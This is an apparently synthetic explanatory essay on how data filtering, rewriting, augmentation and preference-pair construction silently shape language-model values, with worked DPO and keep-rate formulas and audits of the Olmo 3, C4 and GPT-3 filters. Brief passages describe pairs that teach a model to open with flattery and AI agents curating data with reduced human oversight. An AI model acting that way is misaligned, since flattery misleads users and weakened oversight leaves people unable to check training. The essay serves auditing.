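# Data transformations as an unaudited way of specifying model values

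## What data transformations are and how they can specify behaviour

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from examples, which developers rarely use exactly as collected. They discard some, rewrite others, add altered copies, and sort answers into better and worse ones. A data transformation is any step between collection and training that selects, alters, adds or pairs training examples.

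Data transformations can shape a model's values, meaning its settled tendencies in which requests it refuses, how readily it agrees with a user, and which views it treats as normal. Language software rarely has a specification as complete as the one engineers use to build a power plant, which details what has to go in and what has to come out. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that researchers instead define a task largely through data, by collecting example inputs with desirable outputs and adding a way to measure how close a system comes to them. Changing the examples therefore changes the task, even when nobody intends it to.

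### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about how they prepare data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the models' development, and the data and code are public.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a body of text, here about 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. The most common transformation at this stage is filtering, which uses a rule or classifier to select the examples to keep. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6 percent of them with simple rules: a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length and stray symbols, and a requirement that documents contain English. They then removed duplicates and scored the remaining documents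 for quality.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every data selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to include the document and, in some methods, how many times. In one example from the Olmo team, the bottom 40 percent of documents by quality are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

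A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, and much of the rewriting happens here. Rewriting replaces a training text with a version that a language model produced from it. The Olmo team had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, edit worked mathematics solutions for clarity, flow and formatting, and told it to preserve all the reasoning. They also had a smaller OpenAI model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which keep much less of the original.

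In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. For the Olmo models that reason at length before answering, other companies' models wrote most of the example answers. The Olmo team then filtered out examples with incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other developers, as well as requests a text model can't fulfil, such as requests for pictures.

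The next stage is preference training, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. A pair-building rule decides where the two answers come from. One of the Olmo team's rules takes the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family. The rule labels the answers by which model wrote them, without anyone comparing them. It relies on a theory known as delta learning, which holds that a model learns more from a consistent gap in quality between the answers than from the quality of either answer alone.

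Two further transformations, augmentation and corruption, belong mainly to this stage. Augmentation adds altered copies of examples, labelled according to whether the alteration should matter. For instance, a developer might copy a pair in which the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, add headings and bullet points to the wrong answer, and keep the label the same. The copy teaches the model that formatting does not make up for a wrong answer. Corruption deliberately damages a good example to produce a bad one. A developer might take a correct solution, change 7 × 8 = 56 to 7 × 8 = 54, and use the result as the rejected answer. The Olmo team's use of a weak model has a similar purpose but does not involve damaging a good answer.

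The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, transformations act mostly on the prompts. For the smaller Olmo reasoning model, the team had the model attempt each problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. They also found that one source of chat prompts contained a lot of role-play, with a single fictional character appearing 1,284 times, and limited every character to at most ten appearances. Besides cleaning up the data, this limit changes how much practice the model gets at role-play.

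### Constitutions and reward models

Developers have two better-known ways of steering behaviour. The first is a constitution, a document that states how a model should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that it has final authority and that all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text in training, including to make synthetic data and rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec.

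A constitution shows what behaviour a developer is aiming for, so readers can tell whether some odd behaviour is a fault or a decision, and can argue with the decision. It mostly doesn't show how the developer trains the model to behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says it deliberately leaves out training recipes, since these may change while the desired behaviour does not. The company also concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and treats such cases as serious bugs. Data transformations are one way such bugs could arise.

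A reward model is trained to score answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. It usually learns from preference pairs, with training pushing the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. Anyone with access to the reward model can test what the training process rewards by giving it two answers that differ in a single respect and comparing their scores, but the scores don't come with reasons. For open-ended chat, the Olmo team instead used a general-purpose model as a judge, with a written prompt telling it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. That prompt is itself a small specification that people can read.

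### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the older approach. That approach looks for a model that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. A constant, β, sets the price of straying. The best solution to this problem has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. If the reward fixes the best model, then a model, set beside its reference, also fixes a reward:

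implicit reward of answer y to prompt x = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The full formula has one more term, which depends only on the prompt. This term cancels only when two answers share a prompt, so the implicit reward can rank answers to the same prompt but cannot compare answers to different prompts.

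DPO then asks that the preferred answer, y₊, have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one, y₋. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average over all pairs of

−ln σ( β · ln[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · ln[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. At the start the model equals its reference, both implicit rewards are zero, and each pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are now about +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss has dropped to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round pull hardest on the next update.

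The DPO formula contains a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer is preferred, but not the reason for the preference. Any feature that regularly separates preferred from rejected answers can therefore help lower the loss. Because DPO has no separate reward model to examine before the final model exists, the rule for building the pairs is much of what people can inspect beforehand.

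### Implicit specification

An implicit specification is an unstated judgment about desired behaviour that a transformation enforces. The term applies whether or not the developer was aware of the judgment, and awareness varies a good deal between cases.

Some developers make value judgments knowingly. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), senior experts wrote a framework grounded in Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, three groups of specialists judged model responses against it and wrote or revised the preferred ones. Because the framework is written down, critics can see the basis for these judgments and dispute it. The Olmo team also made a value judgment knowingly when they removed SFT examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", but they explained it less. Their appendix on filtering gives a rule for Chinese characters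 (to keep the model in English, they removed responses made up of 5 percent or more Chinese characters) but none for political values. The filtering scripts are public and might show what counted as "Chinese political values", but the report does not define the term.

Other judgments probably pass unnoticed. "High-quality" is an ambiguous target, as Albalak and colleagues point out, so someone has to define it. The Olmo team trained its classifier on examples of high-quality text, which were chatbot-style instructions and conversations plus answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations, and used ordinary web text as the negative examples. A document therefore scores well partly by sounding like a helpful assistant. That may be a sensible choice for a model that will become an assistant, but it is also a judgment about which voices deserve repeating, and the team presents it as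 a technical setting.

Some technical choices affect a model's values even though the rule itself contains no view about good behaviour. Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones, so pairing a large model's answers with a small one's also teaches that longer is better. Ettinger and colleagues noticed this and made answer length a deliberate choice. For chat data, they kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens, because long answers help with reasoning problems but annoy people in conversation.

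The difference affects how an auditor can investigate. If the developer made a judgment knowingly, they can explain it when asked. If they made it without noticing, the auditor can often find it by checking what the rule used as a proxy for "good". A side effect may leave no trace in the rule, in which case the auditor can find it only by measuring the data or the trained model.

Many steps involve little judgment. Stripping HTML tags from a web page removes instructions to the browser and leaves the author's words alone, so an auditor with limited time can pass over it quickly. Deduplication is usually just as harmless, but that depends on how the surviving copy is chosen. The Olmo team kept the most recently collected copy from each group of near-identical documents. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead tested a curator with a preference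 of its own, in models that handle both images and text. The curator's choice among near-identical images was enough to shift a newly trained model's answers towards that preference, with the source photographs and captions held fixed. The strength of the effect depended on how the new model was trained. A rule based on dates has no such preference behind it, so an auditor reviewing a deduplication step needs to know who or what picks the copy.

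### What "unaudited" means

Three tests decide how far a transformation has had the scrutiny that a specification of behaviour deserves.

A transformation is documented when someone has written down both the rule and the reason for it. The reason is often missing. The Olmo team limited WildChat, a source of real user conversations, to 35 percent of the prompts in a preference mix, and explained the limit with a joke: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." The rule is clear, but readers can't assess the judgment behind it from this explanation. Automatic records may help. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) studies AI agents that choose training data and finds that logs of their work can record why an agent selected a dataset. It also names reduced human oversight as a risk.

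A transformation is reviewed when someone other than its author has checked it. It is contested, in the sense used here, when an affected person can object and get an answer, even if nobody has yet objected. Constitutions meet these two standards fairly well by comparison. For example, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, staff from several departments approve the final text, and the company reports many changes that followed public feedback. It is less clear whether everyone who objects gets an answer.

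Calling a transformation unaudited means that it fails at least one of these tests, and the claim is useful only if it specifies which. It does not mean that the developer hid the step or was careless, or that the transformation did harm or even changed the model's behaviour. The Olmo team, for example, put their mathematics sources through about 80 short training runs before settling on five, but the runs measured benchmark scores. Those scores could show that a rewritten dataset improved a model's arithmetic, but not whether anyone had examined the judgments built into the rewriting.

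## Stating what a transformation asks of the model

A judgment is easier to examine when it is stated as a claim that people can dispute. A line of code such as "keep the document if its quality score is above 0.6" doesn't show which kinds of text the rule favours or how strongly. An auditor can turn the code into a claim by working out what the step would teach a model with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to fit the data exactly. Real training departs from this ideal, sometimes badly, but the ideal case gives the auditor a definite claim to start from.

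### Filters as rewards

Suppose that text x makes up a share p(x) of the collected data, and that a filter keeps it with probability w(x). Its share of the remaining data is then

p(x) · w(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all the data that gets through. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly produces x with exactly this probability.

Reward training can lead to the same place. Start from a model that produces text according to p, and look for the distribution q with the highest value of

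(average reward under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and β again sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The best q is p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z′, where r(x) is the reward and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) discusses this result, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals β · (ln Z′ − KL(q‖p*)), and only the KL term depends on q. That term is never negative and is zero only when q and p* are the same, so the objective is highest when q is p*.

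If the reward is r(x) = β · ln w(x), then exp(r(x)/β) = w(x), and p* becomes p(x) · w(x) / Z, which is the filtered distribution. In the ideal case, then, a filter and a reward are interchangeable. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, proved a general version that also covers filters that compare samples with one another. They were studying models that generate images and molecules.

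An auditor rarely knows w(x) for single texts but can measure keep rates for kinds of text, and the same formula gives the new share of each kind. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of documents in formal and informal English, and a filter keeps 80 percent of the formal ones and 60 percent of the informal ones. Out of every 100 documents, 40 formal and 30 informal ones remain, so the shares move from 50–50 to 57 percent and 43 percent. The equivalent reward gap is β · (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about 0.29β. The sentence for this filter is "the model should raise the odds of formal over informal English by a third", and a reader can ask why it should. Only the ratio of the keep rates matters, so rates of 40 and 30 percent would leave half as many documents but raise the odds by the same third.

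Other selection rules translate in the same way:

- Repeating a document seven times, as the Olmo team did with its best 5 percent, is worth β · ln 7 (about 1.95β) over a document that appears once.
- Removing a kind of text altogether amounts to a reward of minus infinity. The remaining texts keep their old proportions to one another.
- Keeping the better-scoring of two samples gives each sample a reward of β · ln F, where F is the share of samples that score below it, as Anil and colleagues show. That is −0.11β at the 90th percentile, −0.69β at the median and −2.30β at the 10th. The rule pushes hard against the worst samples and barely separates the good from the very good, whatever the scale of the original scores.
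- Keeping one copy from each group of n duplicates is worth −β · ln n, so a text with 100 copies loses 4.6β against a unique one. The sentence is "how often people copied a text is no reason to repeat it". This is sensible for spam and more debatable for a prayer or a proverb.

When several filters follow one another, their keep rates multiply and their rewards add up. Five filters in a row that each keep 80 percent of one kind of text and 60 percent of another would turn equal shares into 81 and 19 percent, although each filter looks mild by itself. The auditor has to measure each rate on the text that reaches that filter, not on the original collection. Effects also build up when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on samples that people picked from its own output. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), if people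 pick from a very large number of samples each time, t rounds have the same effect as KL-penalised reward training with β = 1/t, so the penalty for straying from the original model has a tenth of the weight after ten rounds that it has after one.

### How training can miss the target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a target distribution that fails to capture what people want and training that fails to reach the target. Keep rates describe the target but don't measure whether training reaches it.

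One reason training can miss the filtered distribution p* is that no setting of the model's parameters may match it. Filtering and rewarding can then produce different models. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives that fine-tuning on filtered samples minimises KL(p*‖π), which penalises a model π for neglecting text that the filter keeps. Reward training minimises KL(π‖p*), which penalises it for producing text that the filter would discard. Dymetman shows how much the results can differ, using a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. A checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one. After reward training with a very small β, the model wrote the same acceptable sequence 99.6 percent of the time. The model that best fitted the filtered data kept its variety but passed the check only about 39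 percent of the time.

Differences also appear in larger models under ordinary conditions. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained two versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on counting puzzles, using the same puzzles and answer checker for both. One version was fine-tuned on the correct answers from 192 samples per puzzle, all drawn from the original model. The other was trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On new puzzles, the filtered version stayed close to the original model's 67 percent, while the GRPO version scored 8 to 11 points higher. The experiment did not directly test the equivalence, because Chaudhry applied no penalty for moving away from the original model and GRPO also used wrong answers in training. But it does suggest that an auditor should not assume a filter will have the full effect of its equivalent reward.

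Generalisation can also change the result. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker, which accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In the ideal case, reward training removes rejected answers without changing the proportions of the accepted ones, so wrong answers should have stayed at about 13 percent of accepted answers. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, the share fell to 2.5 percent. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16 percent, though single runs ended between 2 and 56 percent.

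This happens because all the problems share the model's parameters. Accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the pattern disappeared. They studied rewards, not filters, but any model that uses the same parameters for many prompts can apply what it learns from some examples to other prompts.

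### Differences that must not matter

Augmentation adds examples instead of removing them, so keep rates do not describe it. The simplest kind for a text classifier adds an altered copy of a text with the original's label. The loss is lowest when the model gives both versions that label, so the alteration should not change the label the model gives.

For preference data, the corresponding label is a tie. Suppose a developer pairs an answer with a copy of itself that has headings added, and labels the pair a tie. One simple way to train a reward model on this is to count the tie as half a win for each answer. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

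−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

which is smallest at d = 0. The target is an equal score for both answers, and the sentence is "headings must not matter". Developers of reward models use such ties in several ways. *RRM* (2024), for instance, applies them to pairs in which neither answer has anything to do with the prompt.

When a transformation adds headings to a wrong answer and keeps the preference label, the reward model only has to give correctness more weight than headings. For example, a model that gives 2 points for correctness and 0.5 for headings still ranks the correct answer higher, even though it also rewards headings. An auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from such data that headings must not matter.

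Even a perfect tie in reward leaves the odds between two answers where the starting model had them, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The same holds for the implicit reward in DPO. If the reference model already adds headings nine times out of ten, a tie trains the new model to keep doing so.

The insight that augmentations carry assumptions about what matters comes from contrastive learning on images. In this method, a model learns to represent two altered copies of one picture almost identically, while keeping different pictures apart. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) asked which viewing conditions a model should ignore, and pointed out that a model meant to recognise the time of day should not ignore it. Later that year, *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued that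 every augmentation builds in a choice about what to ignore. A model that has learned to ignore colour, for example, may do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones.

To measure the loss from rotation, Xiao and colleagues trained one model with randomly rotated pictures and one without, then tested how well a simple classifier could use each model's representations to tell which of four ways up a picture was. Adding rotated pictures lowered accuracy on this test from 61.1 to 43.3 percent, and accuracy at recognising objects from 81.0 to 79.4 percent. Whether rotation is worth including depends on the use. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (Zhang and Ma, 2022) reports that colour changes help with most categories of a standard image collection but harm the recognition of flowers, and that rotation does the reverse. A sentence about invariance should therefore name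 the task, as in "for telling cars from lorries, colour must not matter".

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) disputes that invariance explains why augmentation works. They point out that researchers routinely alter colour and brightness even though many later tasks need them. Repeated brightness changes eventually turn any picture completely black or white, so a model that fully ignored such changes could not tell any two pictures apart. Researchers who wanted a model to ignore colour could convert every picture to grey, but they rarely do.

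In experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, a second network learned to make alterations as troublesome as possible for the model. On photographs with digits laid over them, it often made the digits unreadable. The model trained on these pictures still recognised the digits 94.3 percent of the time, against 86.7 percent with the usual hand-designed alterations, and did better on the photographed objects too (69.3 against 58.8 percent). When letters replaced the digits, it did slightly worse on the objects than with hand-designed alterations, but better on the letters. The researchers suggest that damaging an easy feature some of the time keeps the model from learning it at the expense of other features.

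These results are compatible with the loss that Xiao and colleagues measured, but they weaken the inference that a model ignores a property if its developer varied it. A tie label is better evidence, since it sets equal scores as the target. The trained model may still fall short of that target, as it can with any augmentation. In *PICA-WAM* (2026), a study of robot-control models, training on visually altered scenes made a model's middle layers less sensitive to appearance, but the sensitivity came back in later layers. Those layers still passed 84 percent as much of the disturbance on to the robot's actions as they did without augmentation.

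*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that successful training can make a model too invariant, so that it fails to respond to changes that alter what a picture means.

### Differences that must matter

Corruption, such as adding an arithmetic slip to a correct solution, makes the opposite demand. The loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the original's score minus the damaged copy's. It falls to 0.127 at d = 2 and 0.018 at d = 4, and keeps falling as d grows. Stated as a sentence, the demand is "arithmetic slips make a solution worse", with no indication of how much worse. Unlike a tie, which sets an exact target for d, a corruption with consistent labels only pushes d upward, so its final size depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits the scores. If the labels favored the original in only 75 percent of pairs, d would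 settle at ln 3, or about 1.1.

A model can learn a lot from small, deliberate differences between training examples. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people took examples from a task about how one sentence bears on another and edited them just enough to change the right answer. A model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples scored 44.6 percent on examples whose first sentence had been edited this way. Training on an equally large mixture of ordinary and edited examples raised the score to 64.6 percent, while training on 500,000 ordinary examples raised it only to 54.3 percent.

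The sentence has to cover everything the edit changed and nothing it left alone. If a language model inserts the arithmetic slip and also makes the solution shorter or less confident, a model trained on the pair learns that length and confidence matter too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) calls the opposite problem incomplete edits. Several features may deserve to count, but editors who fall into simple patterns change only a few of them, so the model doesn't learn about the rest. For example, a developer who corrupts only the arithmetic hasn't asked the model to attend to gaps in the reasoning.

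Sentences of both kinds can also be used as tests. *CheckList*, the testing method in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), includes tests that check whether the output stays the same after a harmless change to the input, and tests that check whether the output moves in a stated direction after a meaningful change.

### Pairs drawn independently

In many preference pairs, including those built by delta learning, the two answers come from separate sources, rather than one being an edited copy of the other, and may differ in every way. For these pairs, the auditor can work out the reward that best explains the labels.

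Reward models and DPO normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that answer a beats answer b at σ(r(a) − r(b)). The odds that a wins are then exp(r(a) − r(b)). Now suppose that, for a given prompt, preferred answers come from a distribution p₊ and rejected ones come independently from p₋. The chance of drawing a as the preferred answer and b as the rejected one is p₊(a) · p₋(b), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(b) · p₋(a). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a is the preferred one:

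[p₊(a) / p₋(a)] ÷ [p₊(b) / p₋(b)]

These odds agree with the Bradley–Terry odds for every pair if

r(y) = ln( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

plus any constant, which cancels in comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this result and describe what happens when the independence fails.

Suppose that the phrase "great question" appears in 20 percent of preferred answers and 5 percent of rejected ones, and that nothing else distinguishes the two groups. An answer with the phrase scores ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, and an answer without it scores ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.17. The gap of 1.56 means that when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is preferred 83 percent of the time. A direct count gives the same figure. The phrase is only in the preferred answer in 19 percent of pairs (0.20 × 0.95) and only in the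 rejected one in 4 percent (0.80 × 0.05), and 19 out of 23 is 83 percent. Training on these pairs would favor answers that open with a compliment, even though nobody wrote that rule.

How much this changes the final model depends on β. If the starting model uses the phrase in 10 percent of its answers, the ideal solution raises that to 35 percent at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the phrase would appear in practically every answer, because dividing the gap by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the phrase by several million. Training usually stops long before that point, so the log-ratio predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

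The same two percentages can mean something else if the answers are not independent. Suppose the developer makes each rejected answer by editing the preferred one, and the edit deletes the phrase three times out of four. The phrase again appears in 20 percent of preferred and 5 percent of rejected answers. But whenever only one answer has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one, so the true figure is 100 percent, not 83. Pukdee and colleagues name editing as a typical way to break independence. They show that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, and in their simulations some of the error remained however much data they added. An auditor should therefore find out how the developer made the pairs before computing any ratios, and treat edited pairs as corruptions.

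Even when the pairs are independent, a finite sample leaves the odds uncertain. With 100 pairs in the example, a standard 95 percent interval for the odds in favour of the phrase runs from about 1.7 to 13. This is enough to show that the data favour the phrase, but it shows little about how strongly.

The choice of comparisons also matters. Pukdee and colleagues found that reward models learn best when the two answers' scores are far apart and the data include the kinds of comparison that will come up later. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The two safety-focused datasets had clear gaps between answers but covered the test comparisons poorly, and models trained on them reached 74 and 75 percent accuracy. The model trained on the dataset built for the tested task reached 82 percent.

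### Attributes that occur together

An auditor who finds the phrase in 20 percent of preferred answers and 5 percent of rejected ones may still have found the wrong attribute. Suppose 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected answers are long, and the phrase appears in a quarter of the long answers in each group but in no short ones. This produces the same 20 and 5 percent, but the phrase itself does not raise the ideal reward, so the sentence stating what the transformation asks of the model should be about length.

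*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which compares the concepts present in preferred and rejected answers, accounts for this problem, since a concept can appear more often in preferred answers only because those answers are longer. Comparing answers of similar length is a simple check. It shows whether the pairs favour the concept apart from length, but not how the model will behave. A model that learns to write longer answers will probably use the phrase more often anyway, and a model trained on limited data may learn some preference for the phrase itself, even when length explains why those answers were preferred.

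Keep rates have the same weakness. A filter that keeps 80 percent of formal English and 60 percent of informal English may actually be selecting for spelling, or for the websites where each kind of writing appears. The shift to 57 percent formal and 43 percent informal occurs in either case, but the developer's reason for it and the way to correct it depend on what the filter is selecting for.

Steps of different kinds also combine. Suppose the formality filter comes first and the preference pairs that follow contain formal English equally often on both sides. The pairs alone specify no change from the reference model's odds of formal English, but that model has already learned from the filtered text, so the filter's preference survives. To calculate the combined effect, the auditor adds the logarithm of the ratio of keep rates to the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.1, a gap of only 0.029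 against formal English would cancel the filter in the ideal case. With that gap, the formal answer wins 49.3 percent of comparisons instead of 50, a difference nobody would notice by reading the pairs.

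## Auditing filters that decide which text is kept

The last section used hypothetical keep rates of 80 and 60 percent for its formality filter. Developers rarely publish these rates for real filters, so an auditor has to measure them. It helps to know beforehand which part of each kind of filter reflects a judgment about what text to keep.

### How the filters work

Developers use a blocklist to drop any document that contains a word on the list. One example is the blocklist for C4, a widely used collection of English web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces this blocklist to a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of suggested queries. The list includes the word "sex", which a company might not want to suggest unprompted but which is ordinary in a leaflet about sexual health.

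A toxicity classifier scores each text for how insulting, obscene or threatening it is likely to be. The developer picks a threshold and removes every text that scores above it. Perspective API, a common choice of classifier, was trained on forum comments that people had labelled. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the goal. It also warns that the classifier marks some neutral text as toxic and that its training labels reflect the norms of the people who labelled the comments. An auditor therefore needs to know about both the labels and the threshold.

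A quality classifier, like the Olmo team's, learns to tell a set of good documents from a set of bad ones, which is usually a random sample of the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as the good set. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia articles cite. An ideal classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + b(x))

where g(x) is the probability of x in the good set and b(x) its probability in the bad set. The ranking of documents depends only on the ratio g(x)/b(x), just as the implied reward of a preference pair depended on the ratio between preferred and rejected answers. The values of a quality classifier therefore lie in the two sets of examples.

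In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a filter finds web text resembling the good set, as many developers assume. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a school-level question test. But for most of the good sets they tried, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the good set itself, in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

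This happens because the score is a ratio, so a document can score highly by being very unlike an ordinary web page, even if it is not typical of the good set either. When the researchers divided one good set into ten groups by score, strict filtering made the models better at predicting the high-scoring groups and worse at predicting the low-scoring ones. They conclude that quality filtering works by removing bad text rather than by selecting text that resembles the good set. They also found that a classifier trained with chatbot answers as its good set had learned to treat shorter text as better, which an auditor who had read only the list of good sources would be unlikely to predict.

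### The keep-rate audit

The audit starts with a sample drawn from all the text that reaches the filter, including text the filter rejects. This is easy for a developer who has saved the rejected text but hard for anyone else. Rare kinds of text need extra sampling. With 400 documents of one kind, a measured keep rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If only one document in a thousand is of that kind, a plain random sample would need about 400,000 documents to include 400 of them.

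The auditor then labels each document by topic, by the group it concerns, and by the group its author belongs to. The last two labels need to be separate because a filter can treat text about a group differently from text by its members. A word list can find mentions of women, for instance, but it can't show who wrote the page. Every labelling method makes mistakes, so the auditor should check some labels by hand.

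The auditor should next compare keep rates. Published audits more often report removal rates, but these can overstate or understate a filter's effect on the mix of text. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 6.2 percent of those their classifier labeled White-aligned English, a ratio of nearly seven to one. The keep rates are 58 and 93.8 percent, so the filter cut the odds of the first dialect against the second by 38 percent, which is equivalent to a reward gap of about −0.48β. With a very strict filter, removal rates can understate the effect. Removal rates of 98 and 99 percent look almost identical, but the keep rates are 2 and 1 percent, so the filter has doubled the odds of one kind of text against the other. The auditor should also compare groups within each topic, in case the filter is selecting by topic.

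If several filters claim to remove the same thing, the auditor can measure how far they agree. Simple agreement is a poor measure, since two filters that each flag 1 percent of sentences will agree on 98 percent of them even if they never flag the same one. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, it is slightly below 0. When κ is low, choosing one filter over another is a judgment about which text to remove.

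Finally, the auditor shows people a random sample of the texts the filter dropped, mixed with some it kept, and asks which they would remove, without telling them which texts were dropped. It also helps to ask what harm might come from keeping each text and from removing it, since asking only whether a text is toxic leaves out the harm of removing it.

### What the first audits found

Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist because they built a version of the collection without it. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for racial or ethnic identities. When the researchers checked removed documents by hand, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian"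 and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist therefore removed much of what its users presumably wanted removed, but also material such as legislative debates on same-sex marriage. The researchers recommended against using blocklists on web text.

The blocklist also had the side effect of removing longer documents more often. According to their totals, it removed about 8 percent of documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The average removed document was about 1,400 tokens long, against 430 for the average document that stayed. This is expected, since a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word.

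The classifier labeled only 0.07 percent of documents in the finished collection as African American English, and the keep rates imply a share of roughly 0.11 percent before the blocklist was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore predates the blocklist. It could come from the crawl, C4's other filters, or the classifier itself, which was trained on tweets and may mislabel longer pages.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The articles belong to a single genre, and researchers can match each school's ZIP code with census data. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

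The researchers also studied 10,000 opinion pieces to see which features were associated with a high score. Other things being equal, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Nait Saada and colleagues found that longer texts scored lower when they used chatbot answers as the good set. The filter's scores also did not correspond to factuality ratings for news sites, standardised test scores or literary awards. The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template, but that matters less for testing how the filter treats differences within a genre.

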